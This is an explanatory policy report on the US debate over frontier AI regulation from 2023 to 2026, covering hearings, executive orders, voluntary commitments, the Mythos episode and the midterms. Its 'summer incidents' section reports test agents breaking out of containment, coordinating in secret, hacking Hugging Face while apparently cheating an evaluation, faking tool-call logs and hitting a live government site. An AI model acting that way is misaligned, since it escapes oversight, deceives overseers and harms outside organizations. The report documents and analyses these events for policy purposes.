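# The Washington debate over frontier AI safety, compute governance and systemic risk

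## What is being argued about, and the federal record from 2023 to 2025

The debate in Washington over frontier AI concerns what the federal government should do about the most capable general-purpose AI models, the chips needed to train them, and the large-scale harm the models could cause. People in the field call these systems frontier models, but each law or order defines them differently. The participants include White House officials, members of Congress, think tanks and AI companies, and some have changed position since 2023, OpenAI more than once. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it, and the White House relies on voluntary commitments from companies. Little of what Washington tried between 2023 and 2025 lasted, which helps explain this arrangement.

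### Training, release and the supply of chips

A language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. To train one, a developer starts with random weights and runs text through the model. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of fragments, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips, the model can write essays and computer code.

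Then the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or scores its answers and adjusts the weights to favor the ones that scored well. This training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the refusals, which the industry calls red-teaming. The company then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run or strip of its refusals, and that nobody can recall.

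In policy debates, "compute" means both the chips and the work they do, which is measured in operations, or single steps of arithmetic (often written FLOP). The usual legal threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations in training. An H100, the chip that Nvidia sold for AI training in 2023, can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a data center with 100,000 of them can perform at most about 10^20. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of the chips' theoretical maximum, so it would take about a month.

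Very few organizations can pay for that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that oversight should focus on the small number of companies able to train and deploy such models, as GeekWire (2023) reported. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of those that developers use for training, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the advanced ones. A government that wants to know who could be training a frontier model therefore has a short list of buyers, sellers and buildings to check, unlike with most software. This advantage mostly ends once training is finished, because the model is then a file that a thief can copy at almost no cost.

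### Model safety, compute governance and systemic risk

People in Washington often conflate model safety, compute governance and systemic risk. Model safety concerns what a particular model can do and whether its developer can control it, and the usual remedies are tests, published safety plans, audits or licensing. Compute governance means that the government monitors or restricts AI through chips, data centers or the scale of training. A ban on selling chips to China is compute governance, even though no official examines a model. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure might spread through the banks, power grids and software that come to depend on AI. A senator can consistently support strict chip controls, oppose testing of American models and have no opinion about AI risks to banks.

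"Systemic risk" needs the most care because it has an established meaning in finance and a different one in European law, while American bills mostly target something else. In a 2009 report to the G20, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined it as, roughly, the risk that trouble in part of the financial system disrupts financial services badly enough to hurt the wider economy. The standard example is the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, which did damage through firms that had lent to Lehman and firms that feared their own borrowers had. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for similar threats to the financial system.

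Systemic risk in the financial sense comes from connections. People apply the idea to AI when they worry that thousands of banks and hospitals will rely on the same few models, so that one flaw hits them all on the same day. Ordinary software has already failed in a similar way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

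The EU AI Act of 2024, by contrast, defines systemic risk in terms of a model's capabilities. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the harm must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on them. The risk must also significantly affect the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, whether or not banks depend on the model. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful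 manipulation.

American legislators tend to use the term "catastrophic risk" and define it by casualties and dollars. In the House discussion draft of June 2026, it means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model. If a model helped someone poison a town's water supply and 60 people died, that would be a catastrophe under the House draft. It is also the sort of harm the European definition is meant to catch, but a bank supervisor would not consider it systemic. The supervisor would see a systemic problem in the CrowdStrike failure if an AI model had caused it. However, most of that loss came from cancelled flights and lost business, so it might not meet the House draft's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

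### The tools of federal policy

The quickest tool is an executive order, in which the president instructs federal agencies. Its authority must come from the Constitution or an existing law, so a president cannot use one to create new powers over private companies, and the next president can cancel it. A statute usually lasts longer but is much harder to get. Both chambers must pass the same text, the president must sign it or lose an override vote, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Where a statute already gives a department authority over a subject, the department can write a rule. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version that binds companies much as a law does. This often takes a year or more, and the proposal is not binding in the meantime.

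Officials can also ask companies to make voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a voluntary agreement takes weeks rather than years and lets companies try different ways of meeting the same goal. They add that, without the threat of a penalty, a company can refuse to sign, do only part of what it promised, or change nothing while the public believes it has changed.

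A bill's fate in Congress depends a good deal on which committee receives it, since the chair can let it die by never holding a vote. No single committee has jurisdiction over all of AI. On 16 May 2023, Senator Alex Padilla of California told a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI that he had been going back and forth between it and a Homeland Security hearing on the government's own use of AI. The Senate Commerce Committee also claims jurisdiction over AI. Export controls on chips fall under the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House.

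Members can get around the committee chairs by attaching their measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law this way. The notes to the U.S. Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, list it as division E of Public Law 116-283, the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. Congress enacted that bill over President Trump's veto, which helps explain why members want their measures in the NDAA. However, the bill's negotiators can drop any measure that threatens to delay it.

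### The licensing proposal of May 2023

Accounts of the federal debate usually start with the hearing that Padilla kept leaving, held less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened it by playing a recording in which voice-cloning software imitated him reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing transcript *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for specifics, Altman described an agency that would license any effort above that threshold and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham of South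 Carolina liked the idea and compared it to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license a plant before anyone can build it. Altman agreed that an AI agency should be able to put a company out of business.

Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She also thought that existing regulators could act sooner than a new agency could. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware replied that those regulators lack money and legal powers, which Montgomery conceded. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii also objected to IBM's position, because the same model can write a joke for one person and material for election fraud for another, which makes it hard to regulate the model through rules about uses. But Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast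 either. Altman replied that the license was meant for the far more powerful systems that might follow, not for the models of 2023.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, went further than Altman by calling for a review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, in which the developer must make the case that the benefits outweigh the harms before wide release. He also wanted an agency that could recall a product afterwards.

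Senators of both parties backed a federal AI agency at the hearing; the law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker. Congress created neither the agency nor the license. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate, and the Commerce Committee had focused its hearing on the race with China, as Fortune (2025) reported. He now called prior government approval of models "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a marked shift in posture by some of the industry's leaders. AI systems had grown stronger by 2025, which weakens the defense that Altman had only ever wanted licenses for later, stronger systems. OpenAI has since changed its position again. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do, with common testing and independent assessment, though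 this was still some way from asking for a license.

### The commitments of July 2023

While Congress debated AI, the Biden White House asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. The companies would test new models internally and externally for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber dangers, and for the ability to self-replicate. They would share information about risks with each other and with government, guard unreleased weights against thieves and insiders, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate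 change.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the White House had explicitly targeted frontier models. Where a pledge mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any the industry had yet released, which excluded GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models without such a pledge ever covering them. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied these pledges to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to sixteen.

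The voluntary commitments were meant to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House called them only a first step toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable and had to lead to binding rules. Federal rules of that kind never came, so the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

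To check whether the companies had kept their eight pledges, Wang and colleagues broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each of the sixteen companies had published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

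These figures measure disclosure, not conduct. A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, and a company has a decent reason not to publish how it guards its weights. Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. But the researchers' main complaint still holds. The White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did, so two years later nobody outside the companies could tell whether the promises had changed anything. One visible result is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the signatories announced within a week of pledging to establish or join something of the kind.

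### Executive Order 14110

Biden made his own attempt at binding obligations on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its central term, "dual-use foundation model", meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

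Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to. The company had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them, who held the model's weights and how it secured them, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also applied to clusters in a single data center with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. That is the capacity of the data center of 100,000 H100s in the calculation above, which could reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

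Companies did not need a license to release a model, and the reporting section gave Commerce no power to object, even if a company reported that its model had done badly on every safety test. Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Separately, he used emergency economic powers to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

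The order also covered systemic risk in the ordinary sense. It required agencies to assess each year how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failure and attack, and it gave the Treasury 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks.

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun collecting reports under the Defense Production Act. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had also proposed the cloud rule, and neither rule was final when Biden left office.

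The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on the day he took office, 20 January 2025. The order is the fifty-ninth of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump's opening statement there is about diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and the document mentions AI only in the title of the revoked order. Trump had to write to the Speaker of the House about the revocation in March, because Biden's order had amended an older declaration of emergency over foreign cyberattacks. He noted that this emergency, one of the legal bases for Biden's order, remained in effect, although the duties Biden had based on it had ended.

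Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has made the fuller case against the Biden approach. He argued, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the order treated AI as dangerous and laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, which state legislatures then imitated at great cost to startups. His point about imitation has some merit, but his argument is weaker as a description of what the order required of startups. The order's reporting requirement started at a scale of training that, by outside estimates, no general-purpose model had reached in October 2023.

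### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute outlived the repeal. The Commerce Department had announced it in November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute's staff access to major new models before and after release. Companies could refuse the institute's requests for such access.

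On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would put more emphasis on examining foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities and on resisting foreign governments' regulation of American companies. Its core work changed less than the announcement suggested, since it would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

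Three days after the repeal, Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. They published it on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 recommended actions on speeding up innovation, building data centers and leading abroad. Most of the plan concerns removing obstacles. It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money (an early move in the fight over state law), and it encourages open-weight models.

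The plan does address the dangers, however. It assigns CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, recommends federal investment in research on how models work and how to control them, calls for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, and proposes exploring ways to verify where exported chips end up. It does not require developers to obtain a license or report training runs.

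An action plan binds private companies even less than an executive order does. Trump signed three orders on the day the plan was released, to speed up permits for data centers, promote exports of American AI and keep what he called "woke AI" out of federal purchasing. The rest of the plan depended on what agencies chose to do. CAISI continued to test frontier models on terms the developers accepted. According to Mondaq's summary, the House draft of June 2026 would write the center into law and require independent audits. Without such a statute, a commerce secretary could shrink the center, just as the secretary was able to rename it in 2025.

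## Why the question became central in 2026

In January 2026, House Democrats had a new commission on AI but differed over what it should do. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu of California wanted it to get a federal standard through Congress, while Valerie Foushee of North Carolina talked about making sure every American shared in AI's benefits. By December, some lawmakers wanted a law requiring developers to keep a "kill switch" for their own systems. A model release in April, a series of security incidents in the summer and an election in November all contributed to the change. These events influenced different people for different reasons, and their order helps to separate their effects.

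### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company claimed that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. These weaknesses are mistakes in the code that let an outsider do something the software's makers never intended, such as reading a bank customer's records. A bank's security team benefits from finding them as much as a thief does, but the team has to fix them all because a thief needs only one.

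Anthropic therefore offered the model to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before other developers built something similar. It called the scheme Project Glasswing. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) put the initial group at about 40 technology companies.

On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos. They invited the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important. The meeting was perhaps a little less dramatic than it sounds, since Reuters noted that most of the bankers were already in Washington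 for other events. But Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that the matter was definitely urgent. *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026) also reports that he counted Anthropic's delay of a public release among the steps the government was taking. Anthropic had presented the delay as its own decision.

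Bessent was particularly worried about the system that banks use to pay each other. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that financial institutions had warned Bessent that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems open to attack. The best known of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $4.6 trillion each working day. Private alternatives could not handle all of the traffic if Fedwire went down. Bank supervisors would call this a systemic risk, and the concern reached the cabinet through the Treasury, which had played little part in the 2023 arguments over model safety.

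Mythos may not fully explain why the question became central in 2026. Banks had raised similar concerns for years, and the Treasury and the Fed had been working with them on backup payment methods before the model existed. The alarming description of Mythos came from Anthropic, the company selling it. The Fed could not check this description independently at first because it had no access to the model for at least three months after the meeting, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

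But the officials' reaction was probably not a favor to Anthropic. The administration had little reason to advertise the company's product. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic was fighting the label in court, and an appeals court had refused that same week to suspend it. The banks and other institutions that had access to the model used the months to start fixing weaknesses in their own systems, which they would probably not have done if it had found nothing.

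Members of Congress were also alarmed. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April. The members' complaints included federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, faked pornographic images and AI's energy consumption. Many also worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

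The executive branch acted first, when Trump signed an order on 2 June setting up a voluntary process for officials to examine models before release. Mondaq describes the preceding months as a struggle between officials who feared that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks and others who feared that safety reviews would hold back the industry. It credits Mythos and a cyber model that OpenAI had announced with changing the administration's approach. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* also links the administration's rethinking to Mythos. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to about 200.

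Later that month, the Commerce Department went further and imposed export controls on Mythos and its consumer equivalent, Fable, citing national security. The models went offline while Anthropic negotiated. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations once the government approved.

All of this happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The summer's incidents cannot have caused an order signed in June, although they are often said to have forced Washington to take frontier AI seriously, and that may be true of much of Congress. The administration first acted because of what a person might do with a model, particularly to a bank, rather than because a model had done something nobody asked for.

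### The summer incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a language model that can use other software and take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed testing environment, and no human told them to attack anyone. The sponsors of a new House caucus on AI safety say the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation.

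Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published their findings on 26 August. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* gives the main figures. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some also explored ways to hide or alter records of their actions, for example by faking a "tool call", the log entry that shows an agent using another program. The investigators found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though they called this small-scale.

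OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its models had done this, according to a letter from House members described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. That may have been the most awkward fact for Washington, because much of the case for relying on companies' own testing assumes that a company will notice when a test goes badly wrong.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had left their testing environments and gained access to other organizations' systems on three occasions. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) presented the disclosure as a warning to the financial industry, which had already spent four months worrying about Mythos. Meta also disclosed that its agents had hacked another organization.

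In a stranger case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a *New York Times* report cited by MeriTalk (2026). The applications did little damage, but the agents had sent them to a live government website during what was supposed to be a test.

None of these incidents came near the House draft's threshold for a catastrophe, and a skeptic can fairly say that they took place in tests designed to see how well models could hack. Lawmakers called them "warning shots", conceding that the damage was not catastrophic. But the incidents added the question of control to the concerns raised by the Mythos scare. In April, officials had worried about a criminal or a foreign government using a capable model to attack a bank. After July, they also had to consider a developer that could not keep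 its own model inside a test, a risk that restricting the list of customers does not address.

### Congress in September

The attack happened in July and the investigators reported in late August, but the rush of proposals in Congress did not come until the second week of September. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Hindustan Times, ties the rush to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that his former employer and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. His message spread widely online, and one policy adviser told the *Journal* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Congress is also usually away in August, which probably contributed to the timing.

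On Wednesday 9 September, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing on licensing, also wrote to Altman about the attack. Senator Ted Cruz, the critic of Biden's order, said on the daytime talk show *The View*, "This is scary stuff." He hoped to make progress on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing.

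Cruz also helped spread the main objection to all this. He and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give money to liberal causes and warn about AI destroying civilization. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Some of the groups do have ties to Anthropic staff, so the suspicion has some basis. Coordination could help explain why the resignation letter spread so fast, but it has no bearing on the Hugging Face attack, which involved a different company's agents and which OpenAI does not dispute.

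The alarm spread further in Congress the following week, but not to Speaker Mike Johnson or Trump. On 15 September, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to bring forward bills on AI oversight, security and transparency. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reported that members of both parties pressed Bessent on AI when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee the same day. But Johnson had just told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it. Trump called the fears a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. Johnson then canceled the last day of votes, and the House left for a recess that would last through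 the midterm elections.

The administration softened its position within weeks. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. On 4 October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how government should oversee the technology. Clayton's remarks are the clearest sign that the incidents affected the executive branch. He told an interviewer on 17 October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and he cited the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, as MeriTalk reported. The June order had imposed no mandatory duties on developers.

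### Polls and the rival super PACs

By the fall of 2026, polls found the public uneasy about AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a September survey by AP and the research center NORC. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, while 32% wanted development to continue. Without results from the same questions a year earlier, it is impossible to tell how much Mythos or Hugging Face changed people's minds.

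Two networks of political donors had committed money well before that. Each centers on a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. Its donors include the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter oversight, and Anthropic had given about half of the $80 million that its super PAC had raised by then. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, or at least their executives.

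*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit, gives final totals of more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed, with two of its races still undecided when the article appeared.

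The second record looks much better, but many of those 41 candidates were running in safe seats. In the closer races, Leading the Future mostly lost. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Republicans normally win easily. Several Republicans whom Public First supported through an affiliated committee also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

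The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against Bores, and a Public First affiliate spent about $15 million for him. The super PAC opposing him apparently got the outcome it wanted despite being outspent nearly two to one, but a four-point margin in a single primary is weak evidence of what the money did.

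The victory also had drawbacks. Bloomberg reported that it mobilized AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written far-reaching AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

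The pattern of spending does not fit well with the idea that money put AI on the agenda, because most voters saw relatively little of this money in the weeks when they were deciding. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) relays a CNBC count of filings up to 20 October, which found that about 74% of the $78.5 million that AI groups had spent on federal candidates went to primaries. An analysis by *The Intercept* found that only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays *The Intercept*'s explanation that the industry pulled back once it saw how the public felt about data centers and AI. Leading the Future says that money does more good in primaries, where fewer voters know the candidates.

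Even candidates who win may not support the policies their donors wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules of the kind its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending, though he has an interest in saying so because he wants stricter rules.

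### The midterms and the rival explanation

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will take control of both chambers in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Advocates of regulation read the election and the poll as a mandate.

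Voters may instead have been angry about data centers near their homes, electricity prices and their jobs, and have had no particular opinion about whether a model might escape its developer's control. This reading is less flattering to people who worry about catastrophe, but there is a good case for it.

The backlash against data centers is older than Mythos. Axios noted in January that campaigning against data centers had worked for candidates in earlier elections. In 2026 Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centers a central issue in their campaigns. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. In the CNBC poll, 63% of voters opposed having a data center within ten miles of home, a larger share than wanted to pause advanced AI.

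The NBC exit poll question combined AI and data centers, so a voter worried about a utility bill and a voter worried about human extinction would have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a very similar result but describes it as being about AI data centers. These may well be two descriptions of the same question, since American television networks have usually shared a single exit poll, but the CBS description leaves out AI risk altogether. The question about harm also does not distinguish between harm to jobs, to children and to the human species.

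The "more than half" figure is less impressive than it sounds, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and roughly nine in ten said the same of the cost of living. When asked to pick one issue, voters chose the economy first and the state of democracy second. CBS described the election as a referendum on Trump, whose approval stood at 38%. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), which draws on an AP survey of more than 100,000 voters, found that most had suffered at least moderate hardship from inflation. Democrats would very probably have won the House without any AI incidents.

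Electricity and data centers do not explain the result very well either. Most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, but most of them still voted Republican. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, voters who called electricity a major problem favored the Republican, who lost, according to CBS News (2025).

The two kinds of worry also overlap. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centers near them, while those who expect AI to help are more open to having one nearby. The poll cannot show whether distrust of AI led people to oppose data centers or fights over data centers led them to distrust AI. According to AP, the public also overwhelmingly wants government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which is closer to safety advocates' main concern.

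The rival explanation therefore seems mostly right about voters, but it is much weaker as an account of what officials did. Electricity prices do not explain why the Treasury secretary called in the heads of the largest banks in April, or why Trump, who had promised to keep regulators away from AI developers, signed an order in June asking for early access to their models. Those decisions came months before the election, and the people who made them talked about cyberattacks. Politicians who had been alarmed since April or September could still point to the exit polls, even though voters largely had different reasons for paying attention to AI.

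Voters' motives will matter once there is legislation to vote on. A member who won by attacking data centers can satisfy those supporters with a law on electricity bills, without regulating frontier models. In its legislative framework of March 2026, issued before the Mythos scare, the White House already asked Congress to hold down electricity costs, protect children and respect copyright. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework, though he doubted that they could do so and still persuade voters that they had addressed every concern.

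The new Democratic majorities are also too small to enact AI regulation alone. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that such a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives.

### The caucus and the dispute over a committee

Some Republicans have at least joined the debate. On 19 November, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides' office, gives the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as their reason. The caucus plans to endorse bills, inform members' offices, and bring developers, experts and officials together quickly when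 something goes wrong.

Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the 26 founding members of the caucus, not counting the chairs, were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the seven come from Utah, so Republican support may be narrower than it appears. The caucus also cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, because it is only a group of members with a shared interest.

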